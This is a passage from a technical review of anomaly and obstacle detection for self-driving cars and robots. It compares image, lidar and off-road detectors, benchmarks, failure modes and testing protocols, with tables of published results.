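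De Jorge and colleagues prefer tests without domain shift, whereas Xia and colleagues want tests to include bad weather because vehicles will encounter it. A developer needs both kinds of test to learn whether the detector finds unknown objects in familiar conditions and whether it still works in bad weather.

A detector also needs to keep recognising familiar objects when conditions change. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) tests this and anomaly detection on the same images, using 200 street scenes with inpainted anomalies and bad weather or darkness, and 240 computer-generated scenes. Both sets have labels for the known classes and the anomalies. A network scores badly if it flags every dark road as an anomaly or labels every strange object "road".

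### Harmless oddities

A leaf, a wet patch or the edge of a paving tile can look different from the surrounding road without being a hazard. Size in the image is not enough to tell harmless things from hazards. With the camera used earlier for the scale map, a 10-centimetre leaf at 5 metres and a 40-centimetre crate at 20 metres are both 40 pixels wide. The perspective-aware training of Lis and colleagues removed many false alarms of this kind near the car.

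Benchmarks can hide these false alarms. ComsAmy labels small twigs and minor debris as void, which leaves them out of scoring, so a detector loses no points for flagging them. ISSU also ignores unknown objects that are unlikely to affect a vehicle. These exclusions avoid arguments over whether a twig is an anomaly, but the scores then don't show how often a car would brake for one. A detector can even get credit for marking a harmless object. In a WildDash image, the detector of Bevandić and colleagues marked a forklift and the bonnet of the camera car. Both count as correct detections because neither belongs to a Cityscapes class, but only the forklift matters to the driver.

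Detectors also mistake unusual examples of known classes for anomalies. Bevandić and colleagues show trucks that their separate output flagged as foreign, and *RbA* shows two competing detectors flagging people and bicycles. On the Indian POC images, Mask2Anomaly gave a high anomaly score to an unusual off-road car.

To test for this, a developer can record roads with leaves, puddles, repairs, shadows and unusual vehicles but no hazards. Every detection is then a false alarm, and counting false alarms per kilometre for each of these features shows what needs fixing. One remedy is to add such scenes to the training images, labelled as ordinary street. Another is the depth filter in *UNCOVER*.

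### Missed objects

When an anomaly resembles a known class, a detector can miss it completely, and lowering the threshold may not help. In the ISSU tests, RbA and UNO catch about 80% of the anomalous pixels at a false positive rate of 15% or less. Lowering the threshold further finds almost nothing new until much more of the image is flagged, because the remaining anomalous pixels score no higher than ordinary street. Laskar and colleagues examined these cases for RbA and found objects it had missed entirely or in part. These misses are why FPR95 exceeds 90% in the earlier ISSU table.

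A tester should therefore list each missed object with the label the network gave it, because the car might still brake for an animal labelled "person" but would not brake for a crate labelled "road".

Size creates another set of misses. The next table gives F1 on the ISSU still images for anomalies of different sizes.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Tiny | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
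| RbA | No | 16.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| RbA | Yes | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 17.2 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 29.8 |
| UNO | Yes | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |

All the detectors are weakest on tiny anomalies, which include distant obstacles. Outlier training made RbA slightly better on large objects but worse on small ones, while EAM, another mask-based detector, improved at every size. Placing training objects at realistic distances, or processing images at a higher resolution, could help with small objects. Bevandić and colleagues suspect that running their networks at half resolution made them worse at segmenting small familiar objects.

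Detectors can also struggle with an object that fills much of the image. Mask2Anomaly's F1 falls by 22 points from large to very large anomalies, and UNO's by almost 10. A lorry's fallen load directly in front of the camera may hide most of the road, leaving the network little familiar context. But the separate output of Bevandić and colleagues detected whole foreign photographs almost perfectly, so size alone is not the problem. Adding whole photographs to the training data, as they did, may help. Pixel-based averages give large objects more weight, so a tester should report the share of objects found at each size and distance.

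### Damage to the label map

Training on anomalies can make a network worse at segmenting ordinary street scenes. In the Fishyscapes experiments of Blum and colleagues, the original network had a Cityscapes mIoU of 80.3. Maximising entropy on void regions lowered it to 79.0, and adding a void class lowered it to 70.4. More recent methods limit this damage by retraining only a small part of the network or, like RPL, by keeping the original network frozen. On ISSU, outlier training did not lower RbA's mIoU, which was 57.17 without it and 57.50 with it.

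The threshold can damage the label map much more, as it did for DenseHybrid on StreetHazards. The table shows mIoU on ISSU before and after the system relabels every flagged pixel as "anomaly", at two thresholds.

| Detector | Before | Catching 95% of anomalous pixels | Flagging 5% of normal pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 57.50 | 11.88 | 55.12 |
| PEBAL | 57.50 | 34.20 | 55.36 |
| UNO | 68.11 | 12.03 | 65.58 |
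| Mask2Anomaly | 50.59 | 26.40 | 48.23 |

At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, RbA and UNO lose most of their label map. At the stricter threshold, the detectors lose only 2 to 3 points but miss between a fifth and a third of the anomalous pixels. Freezing the network does not prevent these losses, because they arise after it predicts the labels. Keeping the ordinary labels alongside the anomaly map would avoid the losses, but the planner would need a way to choose between them.

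### A short test protocol

Someone judging a detector for a particular vehicle can combine these tests:

1. Choose the threshold on ordinary footage from the vehicle's own camera, and keep it fixed for all later tests.
2. Insert familiar and unfamiliar objects in the same way, and report their scores separately.
3. Film the same real objects on a closed road by day, at night and in rain, at measured distances. Include objects that resemble known classes and some that nearly fill the image.
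4. Drive over leaves, wet patches, tile edges and repairs in the same conditions, and count false alarms per kilometre.
5. Report found and missed objects by size and distance, with the label that the network gave each missed one.
6. Measure mIoU before anomaly training, after it and after the anomaly map has overridden the labels.
7. Keep some objects and roads out of development, and test on them once at the end.

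A detector with a perfect benchmark result could still miss serious obstacles. If it missed 6% of all the kinds of object that can appear on a road, it would find every kind in a random sample of 48 about one time in 20. Benchmarks also aren't random samples of future road objects, because nobody has a complete list to draw from.

Blum and colleagues also point out that if the street images and the anomalies are both known in advance, a test can't show whether a detector separates the street from everything else or only from those anomalies. Keeping the test objects hidden and replacing them regularly makes a detector limited to known anomalies easier to expose. But each new set is still finite, so passing the test can't establish that the detector will recognise the next unfamiliar object.

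## Detectors that use no pasted anomalies

To train on pasted objects, someone must first choose them. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) argues that any such choice assumes what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". PixOOD and several other recent detectors build on foundation models, networks pretrained on very large and varied collections of data. Their designers hope that such a network's features already separate a crate from the street.

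Not all of these detectors avoid outliers, however:

| Detector | Pretrained parts | Outlier data |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | None |
| Road polygons with CLIP | Mask2Former, CLIP | None in training, but labelled anomalies guided the choice of four queries |
| Segment-level likelihood ratio | SAM | Real road obstacles |
| VL-Anomaly | Mask2Anomaly, CLIP | COCO objects |
| UEM (unknown estimation module) | DINOv2 | Pasted COCO objects |

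DINOv2 learned its image features without labels.

### A score from ordinary images alone

PixOOD divides the image into patches, and a frozen DINOv2 turns each patch into a feature vector. A small trained network computes class logits from this vector, and PixOOD also measures the vector's distance to the nearest typical example of the known classes. It fits a normal distribution to the logits and distances of ordinary patches and compares it with a very broad distribution that represents everything else.

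A threshold of 0.99 on the resulting score rejects 1% of the normal training data, so developers can set the threshold without any examples of anomalies. That rate may not hold on unfamiliar streets, where normal patches can also look unusual.

The patch size also limits detail. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, while the 30-centimetre crate in the earlier camera example is only 6 pixels wide at 100 metres. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* lists an AP of 85.07 for the 2024 version of PixOOD but a component F1 of only 44.41.

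### Likelihood ratios on whole segments

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that a model of normal data alone is unreliable when normal and anomalous features are similar. A likelihood ratio therefore also uses a model of obstacles. For example, if a road crack and a crate both have a density of 0.02 under the road model, that model can't separate them. If their densities under the obstacle model are 0.001 and 0.5, dividing these by 0.02 gives ratios of 0.05 and 25.

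*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* applies this idea to whole segments:

1. SAM outlines a segment at each point of a regular grid. The method discards poor and duplicate outlines, as well as those outside the region of interest.
2. For each remaining segment, the method takes a vector of 2,048 numbers from SAM's mask decoder.
3. It compares the vector with 10,000 reference vectors from free road and 10,000 from obstacles, and averages the cosine similarity to the five nearest in each set.
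4. It reports an obstacle if the average for obstacles is at least as high as the average for road.

For example, if the averages are 0.80 for obstacles and 0.72 for road, the ratio is 1.11 and the segment counts as an obstacle. The method uses a fixed threshold of 1, although the paper describes it as needing no threshold. This threshold ignores how rare obstacles are, which the researchers accept for the sake of safety.

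The reference obstacles come from an internal dataset that a test vehicle recorded in cities and on highways. The method therefore uses real outliers instead of pasted ones, and anyone reproducing it needs their own labelled obstacles. The table compares its results on the hidden images of the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track with those of other detectors that also train on outliers. The overlap column gives the average sIoU of the true obstacles, and the precision column gives the average PPV of the predicted regions.

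| Detector | AP | Overlap | Precision | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-level ratio | 92.0 | 62.9 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| UNO | 93.19 | 70.97 | 72.17 | 77.65 |
| EAM | 92.87 | 65.86 | 76.50 | 75.58 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22 | 55.72 | 75.42 | 68.15 |
| UEM | 94.40 | 49.80 | 76.80 | 67.2 |

The segment-level method's F1 of 78.4 is well above VL-Anomaly's 70.1 but less than a point above UNO's. UNO covers the obstacles better, while the segment-level method makes cleaner predictions. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the segment-level method reaches an F1 of 72.6, nearly 11 points above the best competitor in the paper.

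The method misses any obstacle that SAM does not outline separately, because it then counts the obstacle's pixels as road. SAM can miss small objects that lie between the grid points. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the method misses so many obstacles that the researchers could not calculate FPR95.

They also tried normalizing flows, a type of neural density model, instead of nearest neighbours. The flows separated the two sets of training data best but had an F1 of only 62.7 on the obstacle track, so real outliers can also lead to overfitting.

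### Matching pixels to class names

VL-Anomaly adds CLIP to Mask2Anomaly to reduce false alarms on familiar things such as oddly coloured trees or clouds. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* describes how it builds a text prompt for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes from the class name and 16 learned vectors. CLIP's text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding. During training, a contrastive loss like RPL's pulls each pixel's feature towards the embedding of its correct class and away from the others. A second loss does the same for the mask queries. The anomaly score combines the segmentation network's confidence with two cosine similarities:

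$$S = 1-\max_k\,(0.7\,S_{conf}^{(k)}+0.2\,S_{text}^{(k)}+0.1\,S_{img}^{(k)})$$

The text similarity $S_{text}$ compares the pixel with the class prompt, and the image similarity $S_{img}$ compares the whole image with the same prompt. The image similarity can't locate an object because it is the same for every pixel in the image. Suppose a strange tree and a crate both have a confidence of 0.5 and an image similarity of 0.3. If the text similarity is 0.8 for the tree and 0.2 for the crate, their scores are 0.46 and 0.58.

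Like Mask2Anomaly, VL-Anomaly is fine-tuned on outlier data made from COCO, so it does not replace outlier training. On the anomaly track, it had a higher AP than Mask2Anomaly and lowered FPR95 from 14.6 to 3.5. On the obstacle track, AP fell from 93.3 to 91.0. These results fit its purpose of reducing false alarms on trees and sky, which the obstacle track does not score.

The paper also reports that AP rises from 46.0 to 69.5 on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, but the baseline of 46.0 is doubtful. Rai and colleagues reported 69.41 for Mask2Anomaly on those images, which would leave almost no gain. The 46.0 may be a hidden-test score, since the same comparison gives PEBAL's hidden-test results. In the ablation, learned prompts reached an AP of 69.7, compared with 64.0 for handwritten ones.

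The full system takes 149 milliseconds per image, compared with 120 milliseconds for the baseline. The whole-image similarity accounts for most of the extra time but barely changes AP.

### Gaps in the road

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* adds two steps to Maskomaly, Ackermann and Sakaridis's method, which uses masks that a segmentation network normally discards. It needs no training beyond ordinary segmentation.

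Maskomaly gives low scores to pixels that it confidently assigns to a known class, then raises the scores of pixels in the masks of four particular queries. The newer method takes the mask of a fifth query, which usually covers the road, and fills in its outline. Any hole inside the outline is a possible obstacle. CLIP compares an image patch of each hole with 19 prompts such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one of the known classes gets a probability above 0.8, the method rejects the hole as a false alarm. Otherwise, it gives the hole an anomaly score of 0.99.

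With only these 19 prompts, CLIP can only assign known classes, just like the segmentation network. A crate might get 0.85 for "car" and be discarded. The method therefore has optional prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". If these take 30% of the probability, "car" falls to about 0.60 and the crate is kept. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the extra prompts raised AP from 67.41 to 75.01. On Road Anomaly and the SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, they changed it by less than 0.3 points.

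The road outline explains most of the gain over Maskomaly, whose AP on the same Lost and Found images was 17.20 when the researchers reran it. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than half of the anomalous pixels in this dataset lie inside the mask of a known class. If a "car" mask covers a crate, Maskomaly gives the crate a low score, but the road mask still has a hole there. There is no hole if the road mask itself covers the crate, and an object at the edge of the road may leave a notch that the filled outline does not close.

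The method depends partly on labelled anomalies. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose the four queries because their masks overlapped real anomalies in the ten public images of the anomaly track. The newer method's AP of 92.83 on that track comes from the same ten images, so it is not an independent test. The query numbers are also specific to one trained network, so a developer who trains another would have to identify the corresponding queries again, using labelled anomalies for four of them.

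### With and without outliers on the same images

The next table compares detectors on the 100 public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and the 60 images of Road Anomaly.

| Detector | Backbone | Outliers in training | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Lost and Found | AP, Road Anomaly | FPR95, Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly, rerun | Swin-L | No | 17.20 | 35.72 | 73.19 | 28.87 |
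| Road polygons with CLIP, extra prompts | Swin-L | No | 75.01 | 11.20 | 75.56 | 28.89 |
| RbA | Swin-B | No | 60.96 | 10.63 | 78.45 | 11.83 |
| RbA | Swin-B | Yes | 70.81 | 6.30 | 85.42 | 6.92 |
| Mask2Anomaly | ResNet-50 | Yes | 69.41 | 9.46 | 79.70 | 13.45 |
| VL-Anomaly | ResNet-50 | Yes | 69.5 | 8.4 | 79.2 | 12.9 |
| UEM | DINOv2-B | Yes | 79.02 | 1.62 | 92.86 | 8.95 |

The polygon method has a higher AP on Lost and Found than RbA trained with pasted objects, but it flags almost twice as many normal pixels when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels (FPR95). On Road Anomaly, it performs worse than even the version of RbA trained without outliers. Its paper claims the highest AP on Lost and Found, but *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* lists higher values on the same images for UGainS (80.08) and EAM (81.50), both of which use outliers.

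The papers on the polygon method and the segment-level ratio give no run times. The polygon method runs CLIP on every hole it finds, so its run time probably depends on the scene.

A foundation model is not enough by itself to detect anomalies well. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of InternImage-L, a large convolutional network, into five clusters per image and marked a cluster as anomalous if more than 30% of its pixels had a low largest logit. This gave an AP of 50.02 and an FPR95 of 61.55 on Road Anomaly. The same paper lists an AP of 89.10 and an FPR95 of 8.80 for DOoD, which trains a small diffusion model on the features of ordinary images. In the paper's table, DOoD has a higher AP than RbA trained with pasted objects, so detectors trained without outliers can compete on this dataset.

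### Adding pasted objects to a foundation model

UEM tests the combination directly. It keeps the whole segmentation network frozen and trains a small module on the backbone's features, using COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes. The module estimates how well a pixel fits the outliers ($\tilde p_{out}$) and ordinary street content ($\tilde p_{in}$). The score also includes the largest logit $F_k$ of the frozen network:

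$$S = \log \tilde p_{out} - \log \tilde p_{in} - \max_k F_k$$

In the version with ordinary class logits, the derivation drops the softmax's normalising term because it does not affect which class has the highest probability. But the term varies from pixel to pixel, so the result is not strictly a likelihood ratio. Dropping the term may even help, because the largest logit retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

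The module adds 788,000 parameters to a network of 101 million. The comparison below gives AP values, and "without" means a score based only on how well a pixel's features fit the known classes.

| Frozen backbone | Road Anomaly, without | Road Anomaly, with | Lost and Found, without | Lost and Found, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 32.34 | 65.42 | 5.51 | 43.53 |
| CLIP | 50.71 | 87.84 | 13.28 | 55.84 |
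| DINOv2-B | 64.77 | 92.86 | 15.00 | 79.02 |

On Road Anomaly, DINOv2 trained without outliers does about as well as Swin-B trained with them. On the small obstacles of Lost and Found, it does much worse, so better features do not replace outlier training there. Pasted objects add at least 28 points in every case. The benefit would probably be smaller with other anomaly scores, since the polygon method reaches 75.01 on Lost and Found without outliers.

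Foundation models also improve some older methods. The UEM paper applied PEBAL's score to DINOv2, again with outlier training, and PEBAL's AP on Road Anomaly rose from 45.10 to 92.98, slightly above UEM's. On Lost and Found, PEBAL's AP fell from 58.81 to 51.11, although its FPR95 improved.

Pasted objects still seem worthwhile for a developer who can train a small module, because they take little effort to make and need not change the existing label map. The polygon method suits someone who already uses the same Mask2Former network and can't retrain it. The segment-level ratio makes most sense for a company that has already labelled real obstacles recorded by its own vehicles.

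### What counts as unseen

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and SAM on 11 million images. These collections almost certainly include sofas, giraffes and many other objects that benchmarks treat as unknown. They could also include some of the test photographs, because the images in Road Anomaly and the anomaly track come from the internet too.

This does not break the benchmarks' rules, since a giraffe is still outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, and a detector in a car benefits from having seen giraffes before. But a high score no longer shows that the detector would find an object that none of its components had seen in training. Older detectors have a milder form of this problem, since many start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many animals.

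In the UEM experiments, CLIP detected anomalies better than Swin-B despite a lower mIoU on ordinary streets (77.8 compared with 81.6). The researchers attribute this to CLIP's larger and more varied pretraining data. Those data may have produced features that work better on any object, or they may have covered the test objects, and the experiment can't show which.

A stricter test could use objects built for the purpose, such as irregular shapes made of mixed materials. Testers could photograph these after the pretraining data were collected, next to common objects of the same size on the same roads, and keep all the images private. If a detector found the common objects much more often, it would probably be relying on familiarity with them.

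## Synthetic anomalies for lidar and off-road robots

A lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and measures the distance to whatever they hit. It works in poor light, so it can help a car find obstacles that its cameras miss at night. Each scan produces a point cloud, which lists each point's three coordinates and usually the strength of its reflection. Detectors for point clouds can also train on artificial anomalies, but researchers can't simply paste objects into the scans as they do with images. Off-road robots often use cameras, but their surroundings are mostly earth and vegetation. One recent detector for these robots trains without artificial anomalies.

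### Inserting an object into a point cloud

An image has a pixel at every position, so a pasted dog replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas a lidar point cloud has points only where a pulse hit a surface. Suppose a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. A box half a metre wide and high would get about 100 points at 10 metres but only six at 40. Copying the points from the nearby box to 40 metres would make it 16 times too dense.

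The box must also hide whatever is behind it. If the sensor is 2 metres above the road, a box half a metre high at 10 metres blocks its view of the road between 10 and 13.3 metres, so a real scan could not contain road points there.

REAL, an early lidar method from 2022, makes anomalies by shrinking or enlarging objects already in the scan. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LiON*, point out that this makes the points on a shrunken car too dense and those on an enlarged one too sparse. A network could learn to detect the unusual density instead of the unusual shape, much as an image network could learn to detect pasted edges. LiON therefore inserts objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, in a way that follows the sensor's measurements:

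1. It chooses a random number of objects, six on average, and places each at a random distance and direction.
2. It enlarges each object by a factor of up to seven, because ShapeNet models tend to be too small, and sets it on the ground.
3. Wherever a scene point and an object point lie in almost the same direction from the sensor, it moves the scene point to the object's distance.

For example, if a pulse hit the road at 24 metres and a chair is then inserted in its path at 20 metres, the point moves to 20 metres and becomes part of the chair. The chair gets roughly the right number of points, and the road behind it loses them. But the published rule does not check which surface is closer, so a chair placed behind a parked car would take some of the car's points.

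Reflection strength is the lidar counterpart of colour and brightness. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) calculate it for inserted objects from the material, the surface angle and the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter. They then match the result to the scan's average and add noise. They use these objects only for testing.

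LiON performed better when trained with resized objects than with realistically inserted ShapeNet objects. Its AP on the SemanticKITTI driving dataset was 29.14 with ShapeNet objects, 41.82 with resized objects and 43.69 with both. All three results used a loss similar to PEBAL's, including its energy margins of −12 and −6. The test anomalies were vehicles outside the known vehicle classes, so resized cars may have resembled them more than ShapeNet's furniture did. The experiment doesn't show which kind of training object is better for finding debris on the road.

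### Real obstacles in the STU dataset

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) presents 70 sequences for testing lidar detectors on real road obstacles, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Two sequences show objects the team came across on public roads, including a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as chairs, computer monitors and surfboards on quiet roads. Spotters at both ends watched for traffic, and another person removed the object whenever a vehicle approached.

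The validation set has 19 sequences, and the test set has 51 with hidden labels. Two more sequences contain no anomalies and are for training and checking ordinary segmentation. Nekrasov and colleagues chose anomalies that were not among the miscellaneous objects in their training data, which include benches and rubbish bins.

They labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away but scored only those within 50 metres, because the SemanticKITTI training labels stop there. A car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. The evaluation also leaves out objects with fewer than five points, so it does not measure how well detectors find the most distant or smallest obstacles.

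A scan has around 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen are anomalous. If 40 are anomalous, random scores would get an AP of 0.04%, compared with 0.31% on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track. All the baselines adapted from image methods had an AP below 6%. The network often gave large anomalies a familiar label with high confidence, and in one scan it labelled a chair as a vehicle.

### Raising points from the road

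*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) makes anomalies from the road's own lidar points, so it needs no 3D models. Its procedure, Point Raise, selects a random patch of road with a radius of 25 to 75 centimetres. It pulls the patch's points towards the sensor, raises each by a random height of 25 to 75 centimetres and labels them as anomalous.

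Pulling the points together turns a flat patch into something more like an object. If the nearest point of the patch is at distance $d_{min}$ and the farthest at $d_{max}$, a point at distance $d$ moves to approximately

$$d' = d\,e^{-a(d-d_{min})}, \qquad a = \frac{\ln(d_{max}/d_{min})}{\gamma\,(d_{max}-d_{min})}$$

The factor $\gamma$ controls how strongly the patch contracts. Suppose the patch extends from 9.5 to 10.5 metres away. With $\gamma = 1$, every point ends up about 9.5 metres away, forming a thin upright sheet. With $\gamma = 2$, the patch extends from 9.5 to 10.0 metres, half its original depth.

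Point Raise does not remove the road points that a real object would hide, and it moves points to heights that may not line up with the sensor's beams. A network could learn to recognize either fault, although Li and colleagues don't test for this.

Their detector, REL, has two outputs for each of the $K$ known classes. The positive logits $z_c^+$ represent evidence for the class, and the negative logits $z_c^-$ represent evidence for an anomaly. The anomaly score compares the two groups:

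$$\Delta E = \log\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\exp(z_c^-)}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\exp(z_c^+)}$$

If the free energy is −8 for the positive logits and −3 for the negative ones, the score is −5, and the point looks normal. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the score unchanged, so REL doesn't need PEBAL's energy margins. The loss trains the score to separate raised points from ordinary ones. It gives raised points a weight of 100 because they are rare.

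On the STU validation set, REL had an AP of 10.68 and an FPR95 of 9.60. When Li and colleagues trained it on the unlabelled regions of ordinary scans instead of raised points, AP fell to 1.52 and FPR95 rose to 38.31. Most of REL's ability to detect anomalies therefore depends on the artificial ones. The loss also matters, since a hinge loss with energy margins reached an AP of only 5.31 and an FPR95 of 20.65 with the same raised points.

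### Smoother shapes and a large jump in AP

The same group later developed NDP (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*). NDP raises road points according to Perlin noise, a random pattern that changes smoothly across space, so nearby points rise by similar amounts and form a connected bump. The points move straight up, although the REL paper warned that simply shifting road points upwards would produce unrealistic slabs.

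NDP also multiplies the anomaly score by a learned weight, which depends on how a point's logits compare with patterns learned for each class. The weight is meant to correct for some classes, such as road, having far more points than others.

The table compares methods on the hidden STU test set. An object counts as found if the IoU between it and a predicted cluster of points is above 50%. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall and F1 values, with objects counted separately in each scan. LIDO is the detector of Mosco and colleagues, who do not report object-level results.

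| Method | Outliers in training | AP | FPR95 | Found per 100 objects | False detections per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | None | 0.95 | 81.49 | 26 | 2,300 |
| Ensemble of three networks | None | 5.17 | 58.05 | 17 | 200 |
| Extra class | Unlabelled regions | 3.92 | 78.60 | 18 | 310 |
| LIDO | None | 14.99 | 34.29 | – | – |
| REL | Raised road points | 10.17 | 21.69 | 34 | 450 |
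| NDP | Raised road points and unlabelled regions | 61.31 | 3.30 | 26 | 38 |

NDP's AP is about six times REL's. The paper claims a more than tenfold improvement, but that is over the ensemble, and its table omits REL. NDP finds fewer whole objects than REL, and its advantage comes from producing far fewer false ones. It still misses about three objects in four, or outlines them too poorly for them to count. Its FPR95 corresponds to about 3,300 wrongly flagged points in a scan of 100,000.

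LIDO shows that a lidar detector can do fairly well without training on outliers. LIDO learns typical features for each known class and flags points that don't fit them. It has a higher AP than REL even though it trained only on SemanticKITTI, while REL also used a sequence from the STU sensor. REL has the better FPR95.

The learned weight explains only part of NDP's lead. Without it, AP on the validation set was still 58.69, against 74.24 for the full method and 10.68 for REL. The unweighted score is $\log(1+e^{\Delta E})$, which ranks points in the same order as REL's $\Delta E$. Most of the gain must therefore come from how the network was trained, including the artificial anomalies. Li and colleagues did not train REL on the smoother bumps, so it isn't clear how much the bumps contribute.

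Their ablation does show how much depends on the source of outliers:

| Outliers in NDP training | AP, STU validation |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled regions only | 2.09 |
| Raised points and unlabelled regions, same loss | 11.03 |
| Raised points only | 67.10 |
| Raised points, with a separate loss for unlabelled regions | 74.24 |

The unlabelled regions contain many repeated objects, such as rubbish bins and lamps, which the network can memorise. The separate loss gives these regions a target of 0.9 instead of 1 to express doubt about the label. The softer target makes little difference, since AP was 73.06 with a target of 1. The separate loss more likely helps because it is linear in the predicted probability, whereas the usual logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

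### Street methods applied to lidar

Outlier exposure and free energy, which had worked on images, also worked on lidar. Plain free energy, with NDP's training but no learned weight, reached an AP of 56.88 on the STU validation set. Unlabelled regions again made poor outliers, as Chan and colleagues had found with the void regions of Cityscapes.

RbA's score did not transfer well. On the STU test set, it had an AP of 0.81 and an FPR95 of 100%. This version was trained without outliers, but RbA trained that way had done much better on street images.

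Freezing the backbone, which protects ordinary segmentation in several image detectors, was also less successful. When Li and colleagues trained only REL's additional output, AP fell from 10.68 to 4.04. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered panoptic quality on known classes from 52.73 to 48.98. Panoptic quality is the average overlap of correctly found regions multiplied by their F1. NDP kept panoptic quality at 52.37, while training with an extra class for unlabelled regions reduced it to 26.96.

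The SemanticKITTI results are harder to interpret. The REL paper lists an AP of 67.32 for REL and 44.68 for LiON, but LiON's test anomalies were vehicles and REL's were miscellaneous structures and objects, so the difference doesn't show that raising road points works better than inserting ShapeNet models.

### Editing anomalies out of off-road images

*Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Jiang, Ancha and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model trained only on ordinary scenes to remove anomalies from an image, then looks for what changed. Given an image of a vehicle on a dirt track, the model tends to replace the vehicle with dirt. Unlike some street detectors that also compare an image with a reconstruction, this method does not need to train a separate network to recognise important differences.

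The edited image $x'$ should look like a normal scene but stay close to the input $x$. The method therefore draws it from a distribution proportional to

$$q(x')\,\exp(-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^2)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of normal images and $\lambda$ controls how closely the edited image must match the input. Diffusion starts from noise, so comparing an intermediate image directly with the input would mostly measure noise. At each step, the method instead estimates what the finished image would look like, compares that estimate with the input and adjusts the image to bring them closer.

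The model also makes small changes to normal areas, so subtracting the colours of the original and edited images produces many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues compare features from MaskCLIP instead. FeatUp, another pretrained network, upsamples the features to full image resolution, and SAM divides the image into segments. The anomaly score of a segment is the average difference between its features before and after editing.

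They tested the method on RUGD and RELLIS-3D, which contain 7,453 and 6,235 labelled off-road images. For RUGD, they treated mostly natural classes such as dirt, grass and sky as normal, and classes such as vehicles, buildings and people as anomalies. They split RELLIS-3D in the same way. The training images contained only normal classes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent, with normal classes weighted by how often they appear in training.

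| Method | RUGD | RELLIS-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest stored MaskCLIP feature, no diffusion | 70.5 | 53.6 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to MaskCLIP features, no diffusion | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Diffusion, comparing the noisy image with the input | 62.9 | 46.2 |
| Full method | 70.9 | 56.8 |
| Full method without FeatUp | 72.4 | 47.5 |
| Full method, comparing colours instead of features | 30.2 | 14.4 |

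Most of the performance seems to come from the pretrained features. On RUGD, the full method scores only 0.4 points higher than a search for the nearest stored feature, which needs no image editing. On RELLIS-3D, it scores 1.9 points higher than the best method without diffusion. Removing FeatUp improves the RUGD result but lowers the RELLIS-3D result by more than 9 points, so neither version is best on both datasets.

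The method uses neither the pasted objects nor the outlier training of the street-scene approach. But as with the street detectors built on foundation models, its pretrained parts were probably exposed to many of the test objects in training. The split also separates anomalies from normal terrain, not obstacles from ground a robot can cross, so a rock bed counts as normal even if a small robot would get stuck on it.

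Editing one image takes about 18 seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that a faster sampling method cuts this to 1.8 seconds with a slight loss of accuracy. Even then, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 3.6 metres before the edited image was ready.
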